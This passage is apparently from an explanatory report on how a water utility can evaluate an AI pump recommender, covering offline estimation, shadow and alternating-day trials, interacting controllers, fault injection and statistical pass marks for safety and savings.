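Here π(a | s) is the probability that the recommender chooses action a in situation s, and b(a | s) is the probability that the incumbent chose it. The estimate is the average of the recorded outcomes, each multiplied by its weight. If b is unknown, analysts can estimate it by counting. *Experimental evaluation of offline reinforcement learning for HVAC control in buildings* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the number of times an action appears in a given situation, divided by the number of times any action appears in that situation.

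Suppose the company's records contain 100 mornings on which the reservoir stood at about the same level at 05:45. The level rule called for two pumps each time. On 80 mornings two pumps ran, and they used an average of 210 kWh by 09:45. On the other 20, an operator overrode the rule and started with one pump, and the average was 190 kWh. The recommender would have started with one pump every time.

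A one-pump morning gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5, and a two-pump morning gets 0 ÷ 0.8 = 0. The calculation is:

estimated use under the recommender = (20 × 5 × 190 + 80 × 0 × 210) ÷ 100 = 190 kWh

recorded average = (20 × 190 + 80 × 210) ÷ 100 = 206 kWh

The estimated saving of 16 kWh a morning, or 7.8%, is weaker support for the vendor's figure than it appears, because it is based on only 20 mornings, each counted five times. One reading that is 40 kWh too high would change the estimate by 2 kWh. A worse problem, as with the unlogged street festival, is that the operators had reasons for overriding the rule, and those reasons may be linked to demand. If they overrode it in school holidays, demand may have been about a tenth lower on those mornings. Two pumps would then also have used about 190 kWh, and there would be no saving.

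The method also needs overlap, which means that wherever the recommender might choose an action, the incumbent must sometimes have chosen it too. Suppose nobody had ever overridden the level rule. Then b is zero for one pump, so its weight would be 1 ÷ 0, and all 100 recorded mornings have a weight of zero. The formula then estimates energy use at 0 kWh, which is nonsense. Recording a thousand more mornings under the same rule would not change the estimate.

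A fixed-rule incumbent therefore provides no overlap wherever the recommender disagrees with it. At the water company, the only variation comes from overrides on unusual days, so the records contain the least evidence about alternative actions on ordinary days, when the recommender would do most of its work.

The problem grows with longer sequences because the weights multiply. If an incumbent varies its choices and has a 95% chance of matching the recommender at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance that all 96 settings in a day match is 0.95⁹⁶, or about 0.7%. The company would wait about 138 days on average for one such day, and that day would carry a weight of about 138.

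Analysts can instead train a model to predict the value of each action, including actions that the records lack. The model then has to value actions far from those in its data, and its errors there feed into its other estimates. Wang and colleagues call this problem extrapolation error. In their simulated buildings, the training data had to include some suboptimal actions before the methods could learn a good controller. Records from a network operator who always takes the same sensible action are therefore poor training data. With suitable data, the best controllers in the simulations used up to 12.1% less power than the baseline.

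### A model that ignored its actions

Luo and colleagues met the same difficulty while building the cooling controller. They had less than a year of historical data, all from a controller with fixed rules, and many of its settings hardly changed. They trained a model to predict energy use from the state of the plant and the controller's actions. Its predictions were good, but they often stayed the same when the researchers altered the actions in the input. The model had learned to rely on the state alone, which worked well as long as the old controller set the actions.

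A model that ignores actions is nearly useless for control because it cannot rank them. The controller was supposed to compare up to 100,000 possible actions at each step and pick the one with the lowest predicted energy use.

The standard measure of prediction error did not reveal the problem, so the team wrote tests for it. Each test took a recorded situation, changed one action and compared the change in the prediction with what engineers expected. For example, historical data showed that two chillers used more energy than one at a cooling load of about 200 tons but less at 800 tons, so changing the number of chillers should change the model's prediction accordingly. The team collected a few dozen such relationships and used the average error on them as the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

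To make the model use the actions, the team cut its inputs from 176 available measurements to 50, accepting that this sometimes increased its ordinary prediction error. The model still failed to learn how the number of condenser water pumps affected energy use. The team then trained it only on data from periods when the AI controller had been in control, and discarded about ten times as much data from the old controller. The AI controller later saved energy in live tests at both sites, but the team could not measure how much each fix contributed.

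The water company can run a similar test in an afternoon. It takes a reading from the log, uses the recommender's model to predict the energy use and reservoir level with one pump and then with two, and checks that the predictions differ by a sensible amount. If the level rule always runs two pumps below a certain level, the level alone determines how many pumps are running, and the model may never have learned what the second pump does. The model could have this fault even if the vendor reports 99% forecast accuracy from 50 days of observation.

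### How errors compound

Even if the company learned the immediate outcome of all 240 differences, it would not know how the recommender behaves when it controls the network, because each mistake would then change the readings that follow.

In 2010, the computer scientists Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a bound on the damage for a program that imitates an expert. Let T be the number of decisions in a sequence, and let ε be the program's error rate in situations that the expert's own actions produced. An observation-only log can measure an error rate of this kind, if someone can say which proposals were errors. When each step costs between 0 and 1:

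program's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + T²ε

If errors did not spread, the extra loss would be at most Tε, or one unit per error. The T² appears because a single error can put the program in a situation that was not in its training data, where it may keep making errors until the end of the sequence. Up to Tε errors, each affecting up to T steps, give T²ε.

For the pumps, T is 96 settings a day. Suppose 1% of proposals in the log are wrong. If the recommender recovers from every mistake at the next reading, active control produces about one wrong setting a day. If each mistake takes an hour to correct, it produces just under four. If the first mistake of the day makes every later setting that day wrong, the average is about 35, and the bound allows up to 92. All of these recommenders could leave the same observation-only log, because the incumbent control corrected the situation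 before each new proposal.

The bound describes the worst case, and a real network often tolerates errors better. A reservoir, for example, holds hours of supply. The bound also does not apply exactly to a recommender that is meant to improve on the incumbent rather than imitate it. But the log does not show how quickly the recommender would recover from its own mistakes, because its recommendations were never carried out.

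### Shadow trials in air traffic control

Project Bluebird, a British research project, planned a trial that would avoid part of this problem. According to NATS's *Project Bluebird*, more than 40 experts from NATS (which provides air traffic control in much of the UK's airspace), the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter are developing AI agents that might one day advise controllers. Karp and Iannotta, writing in *Aerospace America*, describe the live shadow trial, planned for 2026. Flight data would leave the control centre at Swanwick through a one-way connection and feed a digital twin of the airspace. The agent would direct simulated aircraft in the twin while human controllers directed the real ones, and researchers would compare their performance.

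Running the agent in a digital twin goes further than logging its proposals. When the agent tells a simulated aircraft to turn, the aircraft turns, and the agent's next decision starts from the new position. Errors can therefore build up without endangering a flight. The outcomes are still simulated, so the comparison is only as good as the twin. Controllers do not know the exact wind or how fast a pilot will climb, and the twin has to represent that uncertainty. Once the agent has sent an aircraft somewhere the real one did not go, live data can no longer correct its simulated path.

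The water company could copy the idea fairly easily by feeding live demand into a simulated reservoir and letting the recommender run the simulated pumps for weeks. A reservoir is much simpler to simulate than a busy sector of airspace, and demand barely depends on the pumps. The energy figure would still be assumed performance, but the company would see whether the recommender recovers from its own mistakes.

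Bluebird's tests with instructors and controllers, published in 2026, used simulated traffic. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues adapted the exams from NATS's basic course for trainee controllers to test AI agents (*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, 2026). An agent controls three half-hour exercises that its developers have not seen. Instructors grade its safety, controlling, planning and coordination on a four-point scale and write a report on each run. A certified assessor then decides whether the agent is satisfactory in every area. The agent is unlikely to fail for an isolated small error but may fail for a pattern of errors. To measure how consistently instructors grade, the researchers had at least seven of them independently score each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by agents.

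This is a better test than agreement, because an instructor can give full marks to a good plan that no human controller would have chosen. The course also teaches trainees to do more than keep aircraft the minimum distance apart. They learn to give instructions that try to keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows. The water company could check each proposal in its log the same way. For example, it could ask whether the zone would still have water if the recommender failed straight after proposing one pump at 05:45 and nobody noticed for two hours.

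In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), controllers watched two agents work in a simulator and commented aloud. They often judged the agents' work below professional standards. One agent treated a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one as a concern, although the difference was only 12 knots. It also kept steering another aircraft that a competent controller would have returned to its own navigation. Neither complaint would show up in a count of collisions or near misses. The study measured what controllers thought of the agents and how well they could follow the agents' reasoning. It did not test either agent on live traffic.

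### Whether advisory mode closes the gap

In advisory mode, some of the missing outcomes appear, because the pumps follow the proposals that operators accept. Suppose that over another 50 days the recommender again differs 240 times from what the incumbent control would have done, and operators accept 180 of those proposals and reject 60. The company now has outcomes for the 180 accepted proposals but none for the 60 that experienced people liked least.

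Suppose the accepted proposals saved 5 kWh each, for a total of 900 kWh, or 1.8% of the energy used. In active control, the 60 proposals that were not accepted would also take effect. If they also saved 5 kWh each, the total saving would be 1,200 kWh, or 2.4%. If they wasted 10 kWh each, the total saving would be only 300 kWh, or 0.6%. The company cannot determine from advisory-mode records alone which total is closer to the truth, or whether one of the 60 would have left homes without water.

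Even the 5 kWh is hard to establish. When an operator accepts a proposal, the pumps no longer run at the incumbent's setting, so the incumbent's outcome is now the one the company can't observe. The company still needs a fair baseline.

When operators accept proposals in advisory mode, the recommender's settings affect its later readings. If operators rejected one proposal in 20 at random, accepted proposals would come in runs of 19 on average, or almost five hours. In practice, operators step in when the reservoir looks wrong, so the company does not learn whether the recommender could have recovered by itself. Operators who accepted everything unread would produce better evidence about active control, but they would remove the protection that advisory mode is supposed to give.

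The operators' judgement may also change during the trial. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) notes that UK controllers must spend at least 14 hours a month controlling traffic to remain validated for the job. A pump operator who has spent a year accepting proposals has had little practice at choosing settings. If rejections fall from 60 to 20 over that year, the proposals may have improved, or the operators may have become worse at spotting bad ones.

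The company can reduce these problems by having operators write down their own setting before they see the proposal and give a reason whenever they reject one. Where engineers judge both settings safe, a coin toss could decide which one the pumps follow. Each setting then has a known 50% chance of being used, which provides the overlap that the old records lacked, and the choice doesn't depend on anyone's hunch. Because the reservoir carries the effect of one quarter-hour into the next, tossing the coin once a day would give a cleaner comparison than tossing it every quarter-hour.

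## Live tests under stable conditions

To measure how the recommender performs when nobody reviews its settings, the water company has to let it run the pumps. In a live test, the recommender runs them for limited periods, with operators watching and the level rule ready to take over. The company compares the results with those of the incumbent control. The comparison is fair only if little else changes, or if the company knows what changed and can allow for it.

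Stable conditions are hard to maintain even in a laboratory, and a water zone with paying customers will be no more stable. At the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Frey, Gregg and Coder ran a pilot experiment in anomaly detection on a cellular testbed. The testbed was so unstable that they could not analyse the pilot data further. They devised a plot, the stabilogram, to make such instability easy to see.

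### Four meanings of "stable"

Engineers use "stable" for several different things, and a test can satisfy one and fail another.

| What should be stable | How the company checks it | What could upset it |
|---|---|---|
| The process is near steady state | A drift test on the reservoir level before the trial begins | The reservoir is still refilling after a repair |
| Nobody is changing the configuration | A change freeze, and a comparison of all controller settings at the start and end | A technician recalibrates the level sensor |
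| The surroundings vary in known ways | Daily records of temperature, rain, demand and type of day | A street festival that nobody logs |
| The model version is fixed | A version number and file checksum logged with every proposal | The vendor installs an update overnight |

A reservoir fills and empties every day, so the company should not expect a constant level. It should check whether the daily cycle repeats, for example by reading the level at 06:00 each morning. One test for drift uses a ratio that the mathematician John von Neumann studied in 1941:

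R = 2 × Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² ÷ Σ(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is the reading on day i and x̄ is the average of the readings. The first sum measures how far the readings lie from their average, and the second measures how far each reading lies from the previous one. If the readings vary only by random noise, R is close to 1. If they drift, they move far from the average while each stays close to the previous one, and R rises.

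Suppose one reservoir's level on eight mornings is 300, 302, 301, 298, 298, 300, 302 and 299 cm. Then R = 2 × 18 ÷ 31, or about 1.2. If a second reservoir's level is 307, 307, 304, 299, 297, 297, 297 and 292 cm, R = 2 × 206 ÷ 63, or about 6.5. With eight readings of pure noise, R exceeds 2 about one time in 20, so the second reservoir is almost certainly drifting and the trial should wait. The test assumes that the noise in one reading is independent of the noise in the next. It would fail on levels taken every 15 minutes, because each reading is close to the last even in a healthy zone.

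A change freeze bans other changes to the pumps, valves, sensors, level rule and recommender during the trial. Staff still have to make urgent repairs, such as fixing a burst main, so the company needs to log each exception with the time, the change, who made it and the days it affected. The company should decide before the trial which kinds of exception remove a day from the energy calculation, because an analyst who has seen the result can nearly always find a reason to drop an inconvenient day.

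### Before and after, with a control group

The simplest design compares energy use before and after the recommender takes over. Suppose the pumps used 1,000 kWh a day before and 920 kWh a day after. That is the 8% the vendor promised. But in a comparable zone without a recommender, energy use fell by 6% over the same weeks, from 1,500 to 1,410 kWh a day, because the weather turned cooler. If the first zone had followed the same pattern, it would have used 940 kWh. Only 20 kWh a day, or about 2 percentage points, can be credited to the recommender:

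effect = change in the recommender's zone − change in the control zone = −8 − (−6) = −2 points

Statisticians call this difference in differences. It assumes that energy use in the two zones would otherwise have changed by the same percentage, which the company can check in its old records. If energy use in the first zone usually falls by 1.2% when it falls by 1% in the other, the cooler weather explains 7.2 of the 8 points and leaves 0.8. If the two zones' monthly changes have often differed by 2 or 3 points in either direction, the comparison does not show an effect.

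Electricity companies have had the same problem with conservation voltage reduction, in which they run a feeder (a line that distributes power to customers) near the bottom of its permitted voltage range so that many appliances use slightly less energy. The usual measure of success is the percentage fall in energy use divided by the percentage fall in voltage. Hossan, Khodaei and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement and Verification for Conservation Voltage Reduction*, tested common ways of calculating it on data from four utilities. With one method, a voltage cut of about 1.2% on one feeder appeared to have raised energy use by 21%, a score of −18. A second method gave −37 for the same feeder.

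Both figures were caused by a sharp rise in the feeder's load, not by the change in voltage. The load had risen by the time the voltage reduction was in use, either through ordinary growth or because the utility had rearranged its feeders. Someone investigated because the results were absurd. If the load had fallen slightly instead, the same calculations would have shown a healthy saving, and probably nobody would have questioned it.

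Mobile network operators usually try a change at a few sites before making it everywhere. In *Robust assessment of changes in cellular networks*, Mahimkar, Ge and colleagues (2013) list what can distort such a trial, including new leaves on trees, storms, students returning to campus, and outages or maintenance in other regions. Their method, Litmus, uses a spatial dependency model to estimate how performance at the changed sites normally varies with performance at untouched ones. Engineers can then look for a departure from that relationship after the change. The 1.2-to-1 adjustment for the two water zones is a very simple version of this idea. *Automated Test Location Selection For Cellular Network Upgrades*, a 2016 conference poster, points out that the choice and number of field-test sites strongly affect how much confidence the result deserves.

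With only one control zone, a single accident there can spoil the comparison. Taking the median of several zones reduces this risk. Suppose energy use falls by 8% in the recommender's zone and changes by −6%, −5%, −7%, −6% and +9% in five control zones, the last because of a burst main. The recommender would appear to save 5 percentage points compared with the average change of −3%, but only 2 compared with the median of −6%. The trial must also leave the control zones unaffected. If water flows from a control zone into the recommender's zone, pumps in the control zone use more energy and those in the recommender's zone use less, so the comparison counts the shifted work twice in the recommender's favor.

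### Alternating days

If the company has no comparable zone, the recommender's own zone can serve as its control. The recommender and the level rule run the pumps on alternate days, so both face much the same weather, customers and equipment.

The electricity company Avista tested voltage reduction on its live network in Washington State, where the regulator required independent verification of the savings. *Conservation Voltage Reduction* (Stern, Higgins and colleagues, 2015) describes the trial. From 1 January to 8 April 2014, Avista switched the lower voltage on and off on alternate days on 25 feeders, chosen to represent the 71 in the programme. The trial lasted exactly 14 weeks. Because a week has an odd number of days, strict alternation over that period gives each setting every day of the week seven times.

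The evaluators read power and voltage every 15 minutes and calculated separate daily profiles for weekdays and weekends in winter and spring. They discarded readings taken while the control system was offline, and runs of identical voltages, which suggested a failed meter. Lowering the voltage by about 2% reduced energy use by 1.4% to 1.9%, depending on the season and type of day. Load on a feeder varies by far more than that in a single day, so a simple before-and-after comparison would probably have missed the effect. Across all 71 feeders, the estimated saving was 42,292 MWh a year.

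A second statistical method gave 42,374 MWh. The agreement supports the statistical analysis, but both methods used the same readings, so a faulty meter would have affected both. The annual figure is also partly extrapolated, because the trial included no summer. The evaluators expected summer savings to be at least as high, citing a study in Pennsylvania.

According to *Conservation Voltage Reduction and Volt-VAR Optimization*, a review of deployments at US utilities, this day-on, day-off approach is common. It depends on keeping to the schedule and recording it correctly. Hossan and colleagues removed some of the "on" data from one feeder's alternating record to imitate an interrupted schedule. The saving calculated by simple comparison fell from 292 to 49 MWh, while the saving estimated by regression (a statistical model that allows for factors such as temperature) fell from 711 to 615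 MWh. The large disagreement between the two methods on the uninterrupted data is also worrying.

In records from two other utilities, many voltages logged as "off" were as low as those logged as "on". Either the log was wrong, or someone had left the equipment in manual mode at a low voltage. When Hossan and colleagues removed the overlapping readings, using a threshold they admit was a guess, the estimated saving on one feeder rose from 169 to 537 MWh. The water company should therefore sort its days by how the pumps actually ran rather than by the schedule.

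A reservoir can distort a comparison between days because pumping can be deferred from one day to the next, a problem that feeders mostly don't have. Suppose the zone uses 2,500 m³ of water a day and the pumps need 0.4 kWh per cubic metre, or 1,000 kWh a day. The recommender is no more efficient than the level rule, but it ends each of its days with 100 m³ less in the reservoir than it started with, so it uses only 960 kWh. The next day the level rule has to replace that water and uses 1,040 kWh. The recommender appears to save 80 kWh, or nearly 8%, but the true saving is zero.

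The company can correct for this by making both controllers finish the day at the same water level, or by adding the energy needed to replace any missing water to the total for the controller that used it. Discarding the first hours after each handover would not be enough. At best, it would remove the extra 40 kWh from the level rule's day, but the recommender's total would still be 40 kWh too low.

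### The cooling trial at two sites

Luo and colleagues used both alternating days and matched conditions to test their AI cooling controller at the two sites. Each plant already had a rule-based Trane controller that decided when to run the chillers, pumps and cooling towers. The building management system could switch safely between Trane's rules and the AI controller, and it kept its own safety checks on every command.

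Each trial lasted three months, and the two controllers alternated daily. The researchers discarded the two hours after every handover so that the effects of one controller would not count towards the other's result. They then grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and building load and compared energy use only within each group. They averaged the differences, giving more weight to the conditions in which the plant had spent more time.

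Because of the weighting, the final figure depends on the weather during the trial. If the water company's recommender saved 4% on cool days and nothing on hot ones, a trial with three cool days for every hot one would show a saving of 3%. The saving over a summer with the opposite mix would be 1%. Hours in conditions that occurred under only one controller have no match and are excluded, and the most extreme hours are the most likely to be excluded.

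The AI controller used about 9% less energy than Trane's controller at one site and 13% less at the other. It kept within most limits about as often, and both controllers sometimes broke limits that turned out to be too tight. The savings are worth taking seriously, partly because engineers had tuned Trane's controller while preparing the sites, which probably made the baseline better than in an average plant. The researchers could also explain part of the saving physically. In some situations the AI controller ran the cooling towers harder to produce colder water, which saved more power at the chillers than the extra tower work used.

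The savings were smaller when the weather was hot and the load was high, although the AI controller still did better than Trane's. The researchers suggest that equipment running near full capacity leaves fewer choices to improve. If the pumps behave the same way, a recommender that saves 8% on average may save little on the days when the company most needs savings.

The trial was only partly stable by the four meanings of the term. The researchers retrained the model daily, and engineers repeatedly changed the software that passed its commands to the equipment. Temperature sensors drifted, and their readings jumped after recalibration. The researchers offer three possible reasons why the savings grew during the trial: more training data, software fixes, and autumn weather that left more room for improvement. All three changed over the same months, so the researchers cannot tell from this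 trial how much each contributed.

Alternating the controllers protects the main comparison from much of this, because weather and sensor drift affected both. But the software fixes and retraining improved results only on the AI controller's days. The 9% and 13% savings are therefore averages over a series of versions and don't measure what the final version saved.

One of the trials ran from 19 July to 1 November 2021, with a pause in August, so it did not cover winter or spring. Daily alternation also cannot test decisions whose effects take weeks to appear. One such decision is the order in which the chillers start, which can change only every few weeks, and the researchers did not let the AI controller set it. The companies that built the controller also ran and analysed the trial, so an independent repeat would be useful.

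### A production data centre in 2024

Few trials of this kind have followed, and Ullah and colleagues conclude that evidence from deployment has lagged behind the algorithms. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), describes one substantial trial. Offline reinforcement learning trains a controller on past records, without trial and error on the live equipment. The controller ran for more than 2,000 hours during 2024 in two server rooms of a large commercial data centre in China, where it set the fan speeds and water valves of the air-cooling units.

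The data centre's operator first let the researchers control four of the 11 cooling units in a room, then six, and later all of them. The researchers measured the cooling units' energy use as a percentage of the servers' energy use, and compared periods with similar server loads. In one room, the figure was 4.42% and 4.32% on two May days under the conventional controllers, and 3.62% the next day under the AI controller. The researchers report savings of 14% to 21% and no breaches of the temperature limits.

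The 21% at the upper end of that range is the least secure figure. It comes from comparing a 24-hour run in November with a baseline of about 14 daytime hours across those two days in May. By November the AI controlled every unit, which may well explain the larger saving. But the chilled water entering the units may also have been colder, and nothing in the server room controls its temperature. The comparisons between neighbouring days in May are better evidence and give savings of 14% to 18%.

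Zhan and colleagues also ran the AI controller for 14 days from 17 June, then the conventional controllers for 14 days from 2 July, on four units in one room. The AI controller used less energy at every server load, and its advantage grew as the load increased. In the earlier cooling trial the advantage shrank at high load, so the water company cannot assume either pattern for its pumps. There was only one handover between the two runs, so anything else that changed in early July would be mixed up with the controller's effect. Switching controllers daily over the same 28 days would have provided 27 handovers.

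The measurements also exclude the chillers that supply the cooling units with chilled water. The AI controller tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly. A fan's power use rises with the cube of its speed, so running one 5% slower saves about 14% of its power. But opening the valves sends more chilled water through the units, and Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that this could marginally raise the chillers' energy use. In the May comparison above, the cooling units drew about 4.6 kW less, so an extra 2 kW at the chillers would cancel more than 40% of the saving.

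### When several controllers act at once

A change freeze stops people from altering the network, but other automatic controllers keep making changes. In the early data-centre runs, seven units in the room stayed under their own controllers, each responding to nearby sensors. If the AI controller slowed its four fans, the other units could speed up to compensate, and a meter on the four fans alone would then overstate the energy saving.

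Suppose the water company also has a pressure controller, which partly closes a valve at night to reduce leakage. It also saves pumping energy, since less water leaks away. A test of all four combinations might give these daily totals:

| | Pressure controller off | Pressure controller on |
|---|---|---|
| Level rule runs the pumps | 1,000 kWh | 950 kWh |
| Recommender runs the pumps | 960 kWh | 940 kWh |

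The recommender saves 40 kWh a day without the pressure controller but only 10 kWh with it, because the two systems remove some of the same waste. If the company switches both on in the same week, energy use will drop by 60 kWh a day, and the recommender's vendor will probably claim most of that saving. The company plans to keep the pressure controller, so it should count only 10 kWh, or about 1%, as the recommender's saving. It can measure this by rotating daily through the four on/off combinations of the two systems for 28 days, so that each combination runs once on every day of the week.

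Two controllers can also work against each other. For example, the recommender starts a second pump to fill the reservoir, the pressure controller detects the rise in pressure and closes its valve further, and the pump wastes energy pushing against the valve. Each controller's own performance measure may not show the problem.

Mobile networks run many automatic functions at once, and 3GPP has written requirements for coordinating them. Its *Self-Organizing Networks (SON) Policy Network Resource Model (NRM) Integration Reference Point (IRP)* lists policies an operator might set for functions that request conflicting values. The operator can give one function priority, prefer certain ranges of values, have conflicts reported, or temporarily ban further changes to a setting. Such a ban is a simple way to stop two functions from reversing each other's changes every few minutes. Operators can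 also set periods in which a function may not start, which would help them keep other automatic changes out of a test.

These policies cover two functions that request different values for the same setting. The pump and the valve have separate settings but act on the same water, so a check for conflicting requests would find nothing wrong. 3GPP also requires each optimisation function to have a performance indicator that operators can compare before and after the function runs. If two functions start in the same week, both indicators may improve, and each function will seem to have caused the improvement. The water company needs measures of the whole zone, such as total pumping energy and the lowest pressure at any customer's tap. It should also test the controllers in the combinations it intends to use.

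### Storms, faults and peaks

Tests under stable conditions may not show how a controller performs when good control matters most, such as during a heatwave, a storm or a burst main, because a careful trial avoids these events or removes them from the data. Avista's trial did not include a summer, and the cooling controller's savings were smallest when the plant was busiest.

A month of calm days can establish an energy saving only for calm days. The company may have to exclude a day with a burst main from the energy calculation, but it should keep that day in the safety record, where it may be the most informative day of the trial. For conditions that never occur during the trial, the company has several partial substitutes for live testing.

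Simulation is the cheapest option. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Evaluation of Conservation Voltage Reduction (CVR) on a National Level* (2010) notes that field results from some feeders are hard to extrapolate to other types, and uses models of typical feeders to estimate the effect of voltage reduction on those types. For the pumps, a simulated heatwave could show whether the recommender keeps enough water in reserve. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) finds that most research on power grids relies on simulation because live testing is too risky. It warns that an inaccurate model can lead to unsafe actions, and that a controller that meets every safety limit in theory may still break them in deployment. Engineers also have the least data for checking simulations of extreme events.

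Hardware-in-the-loop testing replaces part of the simulation with real equipment. The company could connect a spare pump controller to a computer that simulates the reservoir, let the recommender send it settings, and then unplug the network cable to see whether the controller returns to the level rule. This would reveal timing and communication faults that a simulated controller might not have.

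Another option is to test on a small physical copy. Zhan and colleagues built a test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit, because the production data centre could not tolerate any breach of its limits. They compared several control methods there at low, medium and high loads, for six hours each. Two of the rival methods saved energy aggressively but let the air get too warm. However, the test room's highest load was about 8 kW, against more than 500 kW in the real rooms, so its results are weak evidence of how heat moves around a full-sized room.

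Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose to see what happens, and a frozen level sensor is a good fault to test. Suppose a reservoir has an area of 500 m² and stands at 3 m, and customers draw about 104 m³ an hour. If the sensor sticks at 3 m and the recommender stops the pumps, the level falls by about 21 cm an hour and reaches the 1.5 m minimum after about seven hours. If demand doubles in the morning peak, this takes about three and a half hours. An alarm that compares the level with the measured flows has to sound well before the reservoir reaches that minimum.

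The company can run this test in simulation first and then on the real zone for one quiet hour, with an operator reading the true level from a second gauge. It risks losing at most about 20 cm of water. For a burst main or a regional power cut, the company still depends on simulation and on real events that happen by chance.

The remaining option is to let the recommender act only within its tested envelope, the range of operating conditions and actions for which the company has measured performance. This range is usually smaller than it looks. Suppose the company sorts its trial into five bands of demand and four of temperature, giving 20 combinations, and both controllers ran in 14. The trial may have included hot days and days of very high demand, but never a hot day with very high demand. The envelope then covers only those 14 combinations, and the missing six probably include the ones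 that worry the engineer.

Limiting the recommender's actions to this envelope is fairly easy, because the control software can reject any setting or rate of pump starts that the trial did not include. Limiting the conditions is harder, because the weather can move outside the envelope and the recommender's own actions affect what happens next. Su and colleagues make the same distinction for power grids, where software can easily keep each action within bounds but cannot as easily ensure that the resulting grid state is safe.

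The company therefore needs to hand control back before conditions leave the tested envelope, and to check what state the network will be in when the fallback takes over. Suppose a heatwave is forecast and the level rule takes over at 05:00. The recommender has let the reservoir fall to 2.2 m overnight, while the level rule would have kept it at 3 m. The difference is 400 m³, almost two hours of supply at the morning peak. If the level rule has never started a hot morning from 2.2 m, it is also outside its tested envelope. The company could avoid this by setting a higher minimum level whenever the forecast is near the edge of the tested envelope, although this would save less energy on those nights.

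## How much evidence is enough

A live test produces figures, such as an average saving of 40 kWh a day and 50 days within pressure limits, and somebody has to decide whether they justify active control. The company should write down the pass marks, called acceptance criteria, before the test begins.

After a trial, an analyst can look at weekdays only, drop the first week, or compare night-time pumping instead of daily totals. Suppose there are ten such versions of the result, and a useless recommender has a 5% chance of passing each one by luck. If the versions were independent, the chance of at least one pass would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. In practice they overlap, so the chance is lower, but still well above 5%. Even an honest analyst may choose a version that passes, because anyone who expects the recommender to work will more easily think of reasons to prefer that version.

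The company will probably have to choose its own pass marks. In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC tell operators to test an AI system away from the live network first, and to set thresholds for returning control to non-AI systems. The guidance's passages on testing, compliance and monitoring give no figures for those thresholds or for how long a test should last. The agencies add that current international AI standards mostly suit office IT. A single number for every network would be hard to defend, since a reservoir with hours of storage can tolerate errors that a power grid cannot.

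### Better, no worse, and rarely harmful

The company has three different things to find out, and each needs its own test.

| Question | Type of test | The recommender passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Does it save energy? | Superiority | The lower 95% bound on the saving is above the smallest worthwhile saving |
| Is it no worse on safety? | Non-inferiority | The upper 95% bound on the extra minutes of low pressure is below a stated margin |
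| How often might it cause serious harm? | Upper bound on a rate | The upper 95% bound on harmful events is below a stated limit |

For the superiority test, suppose the company alternates controllers for 28 days, which gives 14 pairs of days. The recommender saves 40 kWh a day on average, and the savings in the 14 pairs have a standard deviation of 60 kWh. The standard error is 60 ÷ √14, or about 16 kWh, and the lower bound is:

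40 − 1.77 × 16 ≈ 12 kWh a day

The 1.77 is the usual multiplier for a one-sided 95% bound from 14 pairs. The recommender almost certainly saves some energy. But if its daily licence fee equals the price of 20 kWh, the company should have set 20 kWh a day as the pass mark, and the recommender fails. The upper bound is 68 kWh, so the trial is fairly strong evidence against the promised saving of 80 kWh.

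In a non-inferiority trial, the company decides how much worse the recommender may be, and the trial has to rule out anything beyond that margin. Suppose the margin is two extra minutes of low pressure a day. The trial finds half a minute extra, with a standard error of 1.2 minutes, so the upper confidence bound is 0.5 + 1.77 × 1.2, or 2.6 minutes, and the recommender fails. An ordinary test for a difference would have found nothing significant in the same data, and somebody would probably have reported that safety was unaffected. The shorter and noisier the trial, the more likely that test is to find no significant difference. With four times as many days and the same average, the upper bound would fall to about 1.5 minutes and the recommender would pass the non-inferiority test.

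Regulators in several industries already require a new system to be no worse than the old one. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, trace this principle through transport safety, American medical-device rules and functional-safety standards. However, "no worse" can be hard to judge. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, give the example of a new alarm system that misses fewer dangers but raises more false alarms. Whether it is worse depends on how operators respond to it. If the recommender causes fewer low-pressure minutes but more overflows, the water company faces the same problem, so it needs a separate margin for each.

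The log must also record which kind of failure occurred. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) find that records without this detail can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

The recommender should have to pass all three tests, and a large energy saving should not make up for a failure on safety. A report on dependable software from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, similarly recommends separating a system's crucial properties from the merely desirable ones.

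### No breaches in 240 actions

Suppose operators accept all 240 proposals that differ from the incumbent's choice during 50 days of advisory mode, and the zone stays within its pressure limits. The observed breach rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher. The question is how high it could be before a record with no breaches would be surprising.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain what 95% confidence means here. If the true rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. With n independent trials and a failure probability of p in each, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the bound:

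(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, 240 actions without a breach give a 95% upper bound on the breach rate of about 3 ÷ 240, or 1.25% per action. At the same pace, the recommender would take about 1,750 such actions a year, so the clean record is still consistent with up to about 22 breaches a year.

The 4,560 proposals that matched what the incumbent control would have done hardly test the recommender's own judgement. Counting them with the 240 that differed gives a bound of 0.0625%, which is 20 times too low for a differing action. Applying that bound to the 1,750 differing actions would give about one breach a year. If the company applied it to all 35,040 settings in a year, it would get 22 breaches again.

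Even the 1.25% bound is optimistic, because operators could reject proposals. If they had accepted only 180 of the 240, the bound would be 1.67%, and it would apply only to the kind of proposal that operators accept.

### When the actions are related

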